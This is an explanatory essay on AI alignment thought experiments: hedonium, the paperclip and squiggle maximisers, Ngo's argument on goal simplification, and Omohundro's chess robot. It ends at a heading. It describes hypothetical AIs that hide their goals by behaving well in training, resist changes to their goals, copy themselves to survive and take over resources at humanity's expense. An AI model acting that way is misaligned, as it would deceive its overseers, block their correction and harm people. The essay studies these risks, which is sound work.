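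Bostrom notes that this plan satisfies the goal "maximise our pleasure" only if the digital copies count as "us". If the goal is simply to maximise pleasure, the machine need not copy anybody. It could design a mind from scratch and leave out every faculty that pleasure doesn't require. Bostrom lists memory, the senses, language and the ability to plan among the candidates for omission. The machine might also simulate the mind in less detail, skipping the fine workings of individual neurons. It might look up the results of common calculations in a table, or let many minds share most of the same machinery.

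A pleasure maximiser eliminates variety because using only the most efficient mind design produces the most pleasure. Suppose the best design yields 10 units of pleasure per joule of energy and the second-best yields 9. A million joules produce 10 million units if all are used on the best design, but 9.5 million if split evenly between the two. Repetition doesn't reduce the pleasure, because these minds have no memory of the previous minute and cannot tire of anything. The machine therefore fills all available space with one pattern, which writers on alignment call tiling. It would keep some variety only if variety intensified the pleasure enough to make up for the loss in efficiency.

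Meanwhile the machine keeps increasing E, first on Earth and then beyond it. People could survive only if keeping them alive produced more pleasure than any other use of the atoms and energy they need. Bostrom thinks simulating any existing human brain is unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure, and that we would probably all die.

### Three names and an argument about energy

An older name for hedonium is orgasmium, which some writers spell orgasium. LessWrong's reference entry was titled "orgasmium" before it was renamed "hedonium". The entry once redirected readers to the one on utilitronium, and a contributor objected that the words mean different things. The contributor defined utilitronium as matter arranged to give its creator as much utility as possible. In this account, utilitronium may feel nothing, whereas orgasmium itself feels pleasure.

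EA Forum's *Hedonium*, a reference entry on a site for people interested in effective charity, credits the word "hedonium" to the researcher Carl Shulman. It also lists two uses of "utilitronium", which some people treat as a synonym for hedonium and others use for whatever a utilitarian theory treats as ultimately valuable. In the second sense, for a utilitarian who cares about satisfied preferences, utilitronium would be matter that satisfied as many preferences as possible, with or without pleasure.

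In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) asks whether people who care only about pleasure and pain should hope that humanity spreads through the galaxy. He defines hedonium as computing matter optimised to yield the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium as its counterpart for pain. The Sun puts out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and nervous systems use only part of life's share. If a future civilisation devoted even a modest share of its resources to hedonium or dolorium, the joys and sufferings of ordinary animals and people would barely affect the total amount of pleasure and pain.

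The calculation then needs only four quantities. Let H be the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D the pain that dolorium yields per joule, and let a and b be the joules that the civilisation spends on each. The balance is roughly

H × a − D × b

If H and D both equal 1, a civilisation that spends 3 units of energy on hedonium and 2 on dolorium produces a net value of 1. If the same amount of energy produces twice as much pain, so that D equals 2, the net value is −1.

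Shulman expects H and D to be equal, because pain and pleasure seem to require similar amounts of memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. Human experience suggests that the worst pains outweigh the best pleasures, but he attributes this to evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than one sexual encounter increases it, so the pain of the injury is stronger than the pleasure of the encounter. A designer maximising pleasure would not have to follow that pattern. If Shulman is right, even weak benevolence could make the future good by a hedonist's standards, because a little more hedonium than dolorium would be enough.

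Readers disputed the symmetry between pain and pleasure. One argued that pain is much easier to cause, since stimulating nerves in the skin is enough. Shulman replied that evolution wired animals this way, but artificial minds need not be wired the same way. Another reader expected competition to favour civilisations that spent their energy on growth. He added that if powerful groups wanted hedonium, their rivals would have a reason to threaten them with dolorium. Shulman asked whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Simon Knutsson later pointed out that Shulman's argument covers only the cost of running the hardware, and that hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to build.

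It is a reasonable first guess that pleasure and pain take equal resources to produce, but the guess rests mostly on ignorance. Nobody knows what makes a physical process pleasant or painful, so nobody can check it yet.

### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use a story to test whether a carefully developed moral theory would do better than Bostrom's goals, which are a few words long. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone describes to it. They call it a Golem Genie after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories carries out its orders to the letter. The genie is powerful enough to use methods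 nobody expects, and it follows precise rules without any common sense.

If the genie were given hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. Other theories turn out no better. A machine as powerful as the genie would painlessly kill everyone if it were told only to minimise human suffering. If it were told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. That would be easier than building a world to suit everybody, because different people's desires conflict, and sometimes one person's desires do too.

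In Bostrom's examples, the outcome can be blamed on how the goal was worded. The Golem Genie's can't, because the Genie applies hedonistic utilitarianism correctly when it makes hedonium. Under that theory, anyone with enough power should make it. A person who finds the result horrible must either give up the theory or decide that her horror is a poor guide to what is right.

Because the genie takes instructions literally, defining pleasure is a separate problem. Muehlhauser and Helm describe research suggesting that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to otherwise neutral sensations, and that pleasure is not itself a sensation. A machine that maximised this gloss in humans could make every sensation delightful, or alter people's brains so that they enjoyed lying motionless more than anything else. If the definition covered any reward signal, in a brain or a computer,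 the machine could instead build trillions of tiny minds, each registering the highest number it could hold. Those minds might satisfy the definition without feeling anything.

### The case for a universe of hedonium

Many people value pleasure for its own sake, whereas smiles matter to people mostly as signs of something else. The pleasure maximiser can therefore be defended as producing something good in itself, a defence no one would offer for the smiley-face maximiser.

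The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure or pain motivates us, from ethical hedonism, the claim that only pleasure has value and only displeasure has the opposite of value. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, believed both, but the case for hedonium requires only ethical hedonism.

In *Precis of The Feeling of Value*, Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that we can observe some basic moral facts because we are directly acquainted with the goodness of our own pleasure and the badness of our own pain. If she is right, we have better grounds for valuing pleasure than for valuing honour or achievement, which people from different cultures rank very differently. Pummer (2017) observes that most philosophers who believe in several basic goods count pleasure among them. They disagree with hedonists only about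 whether it is the sole basic good.

Hedonists then appeal to impartiality. If a minute of joy is good because of how it feels, it is just as good in a dog, a stranger or a computer that feels the same. It doesn't matter how simple the mind is or how far it is from Earth. On this view, a trillion such minutes are also far better than one.

Hedonists can also explain why the idea is so unattractive. People picture hedonium from the outside, as featureless matter stretching in all directions, but its value would lie in what it experienced. By definition, nothing anyone has ever felt would compare with that pleasure. Shulman suspects that someone who had experienced both extreme pain and pleasure of that intensity would be less inclined to weigh pain more heavily. People who have known only ordinary pleasures may similarly be poor judges of hedonium's value.

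The argument is also a problem for people who are not hedonists. Suppose a good human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure, along with friendship, knowledge and achievement worth another million. If the same energy could yield a billion units as hedonium, anyone who simply adds up the goods should choose hedonium, even if she values much besides pleasure. To avoid this conclusion, she could say that each extra unit of pleasure matters less as the total grows, or that no amount of pleasure can make up for the loss of the other goods. She could also say that it is wrong to kill people to make room for something better. Each reply is defensible, but none follows merely from valuing things other than pleasure.

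### The experience machine and the pill

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A user would float in a tank with electrodes in her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, since they want to actually write the novel as well as experience writing it.

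Yudkowsky reports a less fanciful case in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would soon be able to simulate the joy of scientific discovery and would replace the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would not take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun that research could not compete. Yudkowsky accepted that too, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

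Yudkowsky can consistently predict that he would enjoy the pills, as he does, and still not want them. His refusal counts against psychological hedonism, although a defender could say that the thought of the pills makes him uncomfortable now and that he is avoiding this discomfort. It counts for less against ethical hedonism, because people can want things that aren't worth having.

People might also turn down Nozick's machine because they distrust it, have children to look after or are attached to the life they already have. Hedonists sometimes test this by reversing the story. In this version, you learn that your whole life has taken place inside an experience machine, and you can now leave for a real life you know nothing about. Anyone who would rather stay may have refused the original offer because they dislike upheaval, not because they care much about reality.

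Hedonium also differs from the experience machine. Nozick's user remains a person, with memories and a varied life, and loses only her contact with the world. Hedonium contains no such person, so someone who would plug into the machine can still object to hedonium. Someone who would refuse to plug in for her own sake could also still welcome joy in simple minds, because they have no achievements or friendships to be deceived about.

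Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from people's dislike of such worlds that "pleasure is not the only thing we value". Ethical hedonists can accept this claim about what people value and still insist that people are mistaken. The claim still matters to anyone building a machine, because it means most people would regard a pleasure maximiser as a disaster whether or not hedonism is true.

### Copies and variety

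The commentary for IEET quotes Yudkowsky on a species of aliens that shares almost all human values but gets bored much less easily. The aliens might spend most of their computing power replaying one best experience, with slightly different pixel colours each time. Yudkowsky compares human values to a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted.

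A stew without carrots is still mostly a stew, whereas a telephone number with a digit missing is useless. A maximiser's utility function is more like the telephone number. If it leaves out carrots, the maximiser will give up every carrot in the world for a slight improvement in something the function includes.

Nobody in a universe of hedonium would be bored, because boredom requires a memory of what came before. A hedonist can say that people value variety only because repetition dulls their pleasure, so they lose nothing by repetition when it doesn't. Those who disagree must hold that a trillion identical joys are worth less than a trillion different ones, even if no one ever notices the difference. But if two children on distant planets have the same happy afternoon, it seems unfair to say that the second child's happiness counts for less because the first child exists. A defender of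 variety could answer that each afternoon is equally good for the child who has it, but that the universe as a whole is better with more kinds of happiness in it. The defender would then have to accept less joy in exchange for variety that perhaps nobody notices.

Programmers could not ensure a good outcome simply by adding variety to the machine's goal. If the machine counted each distinct experience once, it could copy the same experience repeatedly and change one pixel each time. The copies would all count as distinct, but they would lack the kind of variety that makes a human life or a civilisation interesting.

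### What counts as pleasure, and as one mind

A machine that maximises pleasure needs a definition of pleasure, and an error in that definition could be catastrophic even by a hedonist's standards. Bostrom's machine leaves out whatever its definition treats as inessential, so a wrong definition may lead it to remove what makes a mind conscious and fill the universe with computations that feel nothing. The designers wanted it to maximise happiness itself instead of a sign of happiness, but it would still be maximising a sign. Bostrom compares the result to a smiley-face sticker copied trillions of times.

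In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, explored this difficulty by imagining a crude program that keeps a counter called "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats the statement that it has ultimate happiness. If the words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings in English, the program would seem to describe ultimate misery, even though its code had not changed. Its labels therefore can't make it happy. Armstrong argues that for the program's symbols to mean happiness, they need the right connections to the world and to one another.

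Those connections could take up a lot of room. If the bliss involves building on a happy memory, the program has to form and retrieve memories each time it runs. A pointer to memories stored elsewhere isn't enough, since someone could replace those memories without changing the program. If the bliss involves expecting more happiness, the program must be able to form expectations that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A loop that never changes can't do this, because its expectation turns out the same way every time. Armstrong suspects that real hedonium would have to consist of rich, varied agents who were also extremely happy. He would probably not object to a universe full of them, but he doubts that "hedonium" is a good name for them.

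The crude program is a convincing example of something that isn't happy, but it is harder to conclude from it that happiness needs a rich mind. Readers of Armstrong's argument objected that a mind may need a lot of structure to understand the world but much less to feel pleasure. Animals seem to enjoy themselves without elaborate beliefs about their future. If an animal's mind is enough, Armstrong's requirements make hedonium bulkier and reduce the pleasure per joule, but the machine would still replace people with hedonium.

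How to count minds is just as uncertain. Suppose the machine runs a one-minute loop of bliss on a trillion computers. This produces a trillion minutes of pleasure if each computer has its own mind, but only one minute if identical experiences count as one. Armstrong raises the related question of whether running a program many times differs from running it once and playing back a recording. The same question applies to Bostrom's stored tables and shared machinery, which let the machine produce the outputs of many minds with a fraction of the computation. Nobody knows which counting rule is right, and the machine would apply whichever one its designers had given it.

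### A galaxy set aside

Bostrom considers a compromise that does not require settling whether hedonism is true. People could let a superintelligence turn almost the entire accessible universe into hedonium and keep the Milky Way for themselves. About a hundred billion galaxies would still go to producing pleasure, while humans and other animals could flourish in the Milky Way for billions of years. Bostrom says he is inclined to prefer this to turning everything into hedonium, even if hedonism is correct.

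Leaving one galaxy to humans and turning the rest into hedonium would give up only about one part in a hundred billion of the possible pleasure, so a hedonist with even slight doubts about hedonism has good reason to accept the arrangement. People who think hedonium worthless would give up far more, although they would still have more room than humanity has ever used. A pleasure maximiser strong enough to refuse would do so, because a galaxy of human civilisations contains less pleasure than a galaxy of hedonium. The designers would have to write the exception into the machine's goal before they switched it on, and the machine would then need correct definitions of both a human being and pleasure.

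## The paperclip maximiser and the molecular squiggle

Some people defend hedonium, but hardly anyone thinks a universe of paperclips would be good. The paperclip maximiser is the most famous of the simple-goal examples, and people still disagree about who invented it and what the inventor meant by it.

### Two texts from 2003

The earliest confirmed mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. In an argument about hostile AIs, he described what he feared as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this project seems stupid to us only because we judge it with all our moral attitudes at once. In the same thread he cited AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as an example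 of a system that would be superhumanly effective and permanently hostile without being conscious. He mentioned the paperclips in passing and did not present them as a new idea.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses paperclips as an example twice. The first is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, where Bostrom says that artificial minds need not have human motives. One might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, while another might want only to make paperclips and resist any attempt to change its goal.

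In the second passage, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom does not say what the mistake was or what the programmers wanted, and nobody in the paper asks for paperclips. But he assumes that designers specify a superintelligence's original motivations, and he recommends giving it an explicit top goal, so the mistake is most naturally read as a specification error.

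Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly, for the same reason that the paperclip machine would keep its goal, and he finds some reassurance in this. The paper is more hopeful than its most famous example suggests. Bostrom ends it by recommending that people build superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible, because it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

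### Who thought of it first

Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, more than four months after Yudkowsky's message. Archived copies of Bostrom's website show that the paper went online within a few days of the conference. But authors usually submit conference papers months in advance, so he could have written about paperclips before March. The two men knew each other's work, and one may have heard the example from the other in conversation. Bostrom's paper cites two of Yudkowsky's texts but credits nobody for the paperclips.

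In a conversation with the neuroscientist Sam Harris, published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky said that, as far as he knew, he was the first to come up with the paperclip example. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message he remembered writing. In that message, he said, people lose control of a machine's utility function, and the most efficient way to satisfy it turns out to be making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips.

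A later AI-assisted search of the mailing-list archives found no mention of paperclips before March 2003, but it was not thorough enough to rule out earlier ones. It dated the first discussion of paperclips on SL4, a list Yudkowsky had founded, to June 2004, though Yudkowsky was already arguing about a paperclip machine there on 15 February of that year.

Encyclopedias and journalists disagree about who invented the paperclip maximiser. According to its revision history, LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* entry first credited Bostrom, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's message to the extropians. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, credits Bostrom and says that he wanted to stop people from picturing a superintelligence as an especially clever maths nerd. On the surviving evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to mention the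 machine in public, but either man could have thought of it first.

### The factory and the training run

In the popular version, the owner of a paperclip factory tells an AI to make paperclips and gets far more than he wanted. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter, attributes to Bostrom a similar story in which a system has the task of improving a factory's output. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026) leaves out the factory, but someone still gives an AI the single goal of maximising paperclips, and the usual disaster follows. These accounts replace Bostrom's unexplained programming mistake with an order that the machine obeys too well, given by someone who left out everything else he cares about.

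Yudkowsky has said that he meant something else. In December 2018 he described a complete failure to control a superintelligence's goals. It ends up with a utility function that looks random to us, and the most efficient way to satisfy that function happens to be making molecules that resemble paperclips. Nobody in this version is interested in paperclips. The designers might be training the machine to cure diseases or to be a good assistant, but the training leaves it with a goal that has no sensible connection to either. On Twitter in October 2022, he called the popular lesson false and of no value.

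Better instructions could therefore fix the specification error in the factory story, at least in principle, but not the learning error in Yudkowsky's version.

Yudkowsky's early messages do not clearly support his later account. In the February 2004 exchange, Keith Henson, another member of the list, suggested that a machine might start to think about what paperclips are for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, and finally stop trying to hold papers together and make magnetic media instead. Yudkowsky asked why any of this would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He added that people who want something else should not build a machine that optimises for paperclips. This advice is about choosing a goal, so it fits the factory owner's case quite well.

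In that exchange Yudkowsky also described a machine that keeps its target fixed while its knowledge improves. He contrasted it with methods such as training neural networks by reinforcement, which may not keep goals and knowledge separate. His later version is about the goals that such training might produce. He may still be remembering correctly what he first meant, since the 2004 discussion was about whether distant parts of one machine could stay in agreement, and he had no need to explain where its goal came from. But one LessWrong reader wondered why he had waited so long to complain if almost everyone had misunderstood such a popular example.

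Readers who defended the factory story on LessWrong thought it could still teach how precise an instruction to a powerful machine has to be, even if the instruction is silly. Another reader thought the silliness did harm, because nobody would let a powerful machine loose with orders to make paperclips, and people who rightly dismiss the story may go on to dismiss the risk. If designers did choose a bad goal, this reader expected it to be something like happiness.

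### From paperclips to squiggles

Yudkowsky now prefers to talk about squiggles, small physical patterns that have no value except to the machine that maximises them. LessWrong's editors renamed their entry "squiggle maximizer" to match. They also added a historical note, which at first stated without attribution that the intended lesson was about a learning error. A later revision attributes that claim to Yudkowsky.

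The renaming left the entry inconsistent. In GreaterWrong's copy from April 2023, the machine's goal is to make molecular squiggles in one paragraph and paperclips in the next, and the entry still quotes Bostrom's words about turning space into paperclip factories. It also keeps the older account in which the machine becomes powerful by repeatedly improving its own intelligence, but adds that this isn't essential. If society has already handed most of its work to automated systems, a less capable machine might take them over with some narrow trick.

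Several readers objected that the editors had merged two different ideas. One argued that a literal paperclip maximiser, as most people understand it, is not a squiggle maximiser, and that a shared origin does not give two ideas the same meaning. Another disliked that the change relabelled older posts, whose authors had been writing about paperclips.

These readers were right. A post about a badly chosen instruction may be correct about instructions but irrelevant to what training does, and treating it as a post about squiggles makes it harder to understand. Yudkowsky's meaning in 2003 matters to the history of the example, but it doesn't determine what other people have meant by it since.

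One reader also objected that the new name needed an argument to support it. This reader was happy to use the paperclip story with beginners because nobody takes it for a forecast. The squiggle maximiser, however, seemed to be a forecast of what a machine would do with the universe after killing everyone, and the reader had seen no argument that squiggles were a more likely goal than paperclips or anything else.

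### Ngo's argument

In July 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published an argument of the kind this reader was asking for. He presented it as the version of Yudkowsky's view that he wished he had known a few years earlier, but did not claim that he believed it or that Yudkowsky would. The argument has three premises.

The first is that a more intelligent mind has to compress its picture of the world. Ngo takes intelligence to be the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph doesn't need to remember every pixel, because "a cat on a sofa" captures most of what matters. Scientific laws summarise enormous numbers of observations in the same way. Ngo thinks this holds however engineers build the machine, just as scientists need concise theories whether their ideas come from debate, solitary work or dreams. A superintelligence would therefore be under strong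 pressure to represent things as simply as possible.

According to the second premise, the simplest goals are those that a machine can evaluate piece by piece and that apply almost everywhere. Suppose a machine divides the universe into regions r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. Its goal is what Ngo calls linearly decomposable if

U = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + … + u(rₙ)

where u is a rule for scoring one region by itself. Counting squiggles works this way. If one cubic metre contains three squiggles and the next contains five, the two together score eight, whatever surrounds them. Nobody can judge a novel by marking each page separately and adding up the marks, because a good ending depends on what came before it. A machine with a decomposable goal needs only one small rule, which it can apply over and over again.

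Goals can also be decomposable across possible outcomes. This can be true even of an agent that dislikes risk, as a commenter pointed out after Ngo suggested that such an agent would be an exception. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the number of squiggles. A coin toss between 100 squiggles and none then has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as 25 squiggles for certain. The agent is cautious, because it values a toss that yields 50 squiggles on average no more than a certain 25. But it still adds up its scores across outcomes and prefers more squiggles to fewer.

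A goal with wide scope applies over a vast area. A narrower goal, such as "Make as many squiggles as possible in this room", would require a machine to know whether the doorway counts as part of the room, and what happens if someone knocks down a wall. Ngo thinks it would be simpler to draw the boundary with a concept from physics, such as everything a signal from here could ever reach. He first argued for goals with no limit, but changed this after the researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions break the usual rules of rational choice.

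This premise is weaker than the first. A superintelligence would presumably already understand rooms for other purposes, so limiting a goal to one room might take little extra description. Ngo himself calls arguments about which goals are simplest vague and speculative, and claims only that the premise is plausible.

The third premise is that the pressure towards simplicity would push a machine's goals all the way to something like squiggles. Training seems to prevent this, because a machine that made squiggles when people wanted something else would get less reward. Ngo replies that a machine with squiggles as its goal might, like the smile machine, behave well during training as a strategy. Almost any goal of wide scope could produce the same good behaviour.

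Training often includes regularisation, which favours simpler networks. Some people hope that regularisation would gradually remove a bad goal while the machine was hiding it, but Ngo fears that it could make the machine's goals steadily worse without changing its behaviour. If the machine behaves equally well whatever its goal, regularisation would favour the simplest goal, which may be to make squiggles.

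### The comparison with utilitarians

Ngo thinks something similar happens to people who become utilitarians. They begin with many values, such as honesty, kindness and dignity, and look for a principle that explains them all. They decide that honesty and kindness matter because they usually increase welfare, and treat the old values as rough guides to doing so. They behave much as before in ordinary life, but may reach radically different conclusions in unusual cases, such as philosophers' thought experiments.

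Utilitarians then have to define welfare, and Ngo compares three answers. Some utilitarians list good things. The list covers most of what people care about but takes a long time to spell out. Others say welfare is getting what you want. This theory is shorter, but it has to count pointless desires along with sensible ones, and it still needs a definition of desire. Hedonists count only pleasure, so their theory is the simplest of the three but leaves out the most.

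If scientists could identify the smallest brain circuit that produces pleasure, a hedonist who wanted to fill the universe with hedonium would want as many copies of that circuit as possible. Ngo regards this as a kind of squiggle maximisation. He argues that AI systems would come to resemble extreme hedonists, except that their favourite pattern would appeal to even fewer people. He also says that sympathy for hedonistic utilitarianism correlates with intelligence, and calls this a somewhat worrying sign.

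The comparison shows that a thoughtful mind can move from many values to one, but it is poor evidence that most intelligent minds would. Many people who think hard about ethics see what the hedonist's simplifications imply and reject them, often because they find hedonium repellent. They treat their attachment to friendship or knowledge as evidence against the simple theory. A machine could be just as unwilling to give up what it already valued.

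### Simple descriptions and simple goals

The main objection in the comments was that Ngo had confused a simple goal with a simple description of a goal. One commenter imagined a crude program that has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the whole numbers up to ten. After an upgrade, it has the concept of an even number and can describe its task in two words instead of listing five numbers, but it still accepts the same five. Similarly, a machine that wanted people to flourish might find a more elegant way to represent flourishing and still want it.

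Ngo replied that some goals stop making sense when the concepts behind them change. Someone who believes the Earth is flat may long to reach its edge. After learning that it is round, they could keep exactly the same goal only by maintaining an elaborate imaginary world with faked photographs from space and different laws of physics. They are more likely to adopt a similar goal that makes sense, such as reaching the poles or going into space. Even a concept that survives may turn out to have unclear boundaries. Air is about 78 per cent nitrogen and 21 per cent oxygen, and a machine that cared about air would have to decide whether slightly different mixtures counted. It might find it easier to care about gases in general.

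This is a good answer to the claim that better understanding never changes a goal, but much weaker evidence that goals change in the direction of squiggles. A wish to go into space is not obviously simpler than a wish to reach the edge of the Earth, and it is no closer to wanting copies of a tiny pattern. The commenter accepted that some goals might shift in translation, but expected the shifts to be small.

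Another reader argued that a dog is more intelligent than a single-celled paramecium and seems to have more complicated goals, and that people have more complicated goals than dogs. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people could not understand. A more intelligent mind might describe each thing more concisely, but it also thinks about many more things, and some of these become new goals. The first commenter had noticed something similar while growing up, and had come to appreciate more deeply how complicated the things worth caring about are.

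Even if a machine's goals did become simple, they might not concern physical patterns. Another commenter expected advanced agents to care about abstract things, such as mathematical structures and how algorithms behave. Such an agent would want computronium, and would care about the shape of the matter only because some shapes compute more efficiently.

### Ngo's second thoughts

In a follow-up, Ngo raised three objections. The first is that a mind can compress its knowledge too far. In theory, someone could derive all of chemistry from the laws of particle physics, but it would take far too long to be useful. People and language models therefore store a vast number of particular facts that they can recall immediately, and Ngo expects superintelligences to do so too. A park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers what she knows about individual animals, but she now understands how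 those facts fit together and can make better guesses about a species new to the park.

Ngo therefore replaced his first premise with the claim only that greater intelligence makes a mind more systematic, with a few general principles at the top and many particular facts beneath them. This is easier to believe, but it leaves more room for complicated goals, because a machine might organise its values under a general principle, as the ranger organises her facts, and still keep those values.

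His second objection is that beliefs have to match the world but goals do not, so the pressure to simplify beliefs may not apply to goals. Ngo found this less convincing, because he thinks the line between goals and beliefs is blurred: wanting something is close to believing that it would be good. An agent also has practical reasons to tidy up its goals. If they conflict and it has no principle for settling the conflicts, it will struggle to act consistently, and a powerful agent will keep meeting strange cases that its old goals do not cover.

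The third objection is that goals may stop changing long before they become simple. People will try to prevent the drift, for instance by examining the inside of a network or testing it on difficult cases. Ngo puts more weight on the possibility that AI systems will prevent it themselves. Like Gandhi refusing the pill, they would have a reason to keep their present goals, however intelligent they became, and they might even accept being less intelligent in exchange.

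This last point is a problem for the squiggle story, in which the paperclip machine is dangerous partly because it refuses to let anyone change its goal. A machine that protects its goals that well should not let them decay into squiggles either. The drift would have to happen before the machine could recognise and resist it, or the machine would have to regard each simplification as a clearer statement of what it had wanted all along, as some utilitarians do. Ngo found the objection compelling enough to ask whether theories of ideal agents should treat preserving existing goals as equally fundamental to simplicity. But he noted that it counts mainly against squiggles. The objection does not apply to a machine that preserves a complicated bad goal.

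### What Yudkowsky would bet on

Yudkowsky said in the discussion of Ngo's first post that the size of the squiggles was unimportant, and that they could be giant mechanical clocks or coils of nickel as big as a solar system. His argument depends on the squiggles being worthless, even to someone with the broadest idea of what could have value. He does expect them to be small, because a machine that scores a point for each item can make more of them if each one uses less material.

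Hedonium may not be a squiggle by this test, because a generous observer could well see value in so much joy. Ngo includes hedonium because it is a small pattern that a machine would copy endlessly. For Yudkowsky, a universe full of enormous, intricate and pointless clocks would be a better example.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky suggested odds of "maybe 1:3 against", or one in four among superintelligences that nobody controls. He said that he had never considered the question before that day and that the figure might be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. If that margin applies to the odds, one order of magnitude gives a range from about 3 to 77 per cent, and two give a range from about 0.3 to 97 per cent. The figure is therefore almost useless as a forecast, but it does show that the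 person most closely associated with squiggles thought some other goal more likely than not.

He also told Ngo that he would not be shocked if such machines had goals far more complicated than human ones. Training might produce preferences much faster than evolution and experience do in people, and a good share of these might survive the machine's reflection, though he thought this second step much less likely than the first. Alternatively, random details might appear in the machine's first attempts at reflection and then become permanent.

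Ngo wanted to explain why some of a superintelligence's goals might be to fill the universe with squiggles. He did not claim that it would have only one goal either. Another participant recalled Yudkowsky saying that a superintelligence aiming to fill the universe with sixteen kinds of thing would wipe out humanity just as one aiming for a single kind would. That is plausible if none of the sixteen requires people. If one of them were living human beings, some people might survive, though the superintelligence would control how they lived.

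## Examples built to isolate one difficulty: theorems, fixed quotas and diamonds

The smiley-face, pleasure and paperclip examples leave open why the machine is dangerous. The cause could be that its product takes up space, that its goal has no limit, or that its designers relied on a word too vague to turn into code. Three further examples each remove one of these possible causes. A machine whose goal is to prove a theorem has no physical product, a goal of making exactly one million paperclips is finite, and a goal of making diamonds can be defined in chemical terms.

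### A proof that costs a solar system

The Alignment Forum entry *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe* describes a machine that uses up the whole solar system making computronium to settle the Riemann hypothesis. According to the entry, the idea may have come from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who phrased it slightly differently.

Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the cost of humanity's long-term potential. It differs from perverse instantiation because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be exactly what the mathematicians wanted, and the harm would come from the equipment used to find it.

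Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if it settles the hypothesis and 0 if it never does. It has a 60 per cent chance of success with its original computers and a 70 per cent chance with a planet's worth of computronium. Converting the planet then raises its expected utility by 0.1, and the people living there don't enter the calculation. The machine would convert the planet even if this raised its chances only to 60.001 per cent, provided that doing so didn't lower them in some other way.

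The machine might stop needing more matter once it finds a proof. But if the hypothesis can be neither proved nor refuted from the machine's axioms, the search and the need for matter would never end. Bostrom also describes a machine whose only goal is to calculate more decimal places of pi, a task with no stopping point.

The goal is more closely tied to the physical world than it looks. A machine can't change whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it can bring about an event, such as a finished proof in its memory, and more hardware makes that event more likely. A program that only searches through strings of symbols doesn't have such an event as its goal, so the objection that Responsible Intelligent Systems raised about chess programs applies equally to an ordinary theorem prover. The Riemann example assumes a machine that already makes plans about its own hardware.

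### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) made the same point with chess, asking at the start of *The Basic AI Drives*, "Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" He presented the paper in March 2008 at a conference in Memphis, where an earlier speaker on the ethics of military robots had joked that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro told the audience that even chess machines could be harmful and that his robot would behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess.

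The robot's chess goal makes things other than chess useful to it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, the robot wants money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Machines like it also have a reason to copy themselves and spread the copies over a wide area, so that no single accident destroys them all. The original would still try to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to chess than of any copy's.

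Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent this by adding prohibitions one at a time. If they made the robot feel something like nausea at the thought of rewriting its own code, it might build a second machine to do the calculations it could not do itself. This is plausible if the nausea only gets in the way of playing more chess, but less so if the designers also made the robot dislike the result of rewriting its code, since it would then dislike the second machine too.

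Chess and number theory are useful examples because they seem harmless. If even these goals give a machine reasons to seek power, it may be hard to think of a useful goal that doesn't. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad identifies this as a main support for the claim that alignment is difficult, and he disputes it. A few harmless-sounding goals that go wrong do not show that every useful goal would. An obvious candidate for a counterexample is a goal that the machine can finish.

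### Exactly one million paperclips

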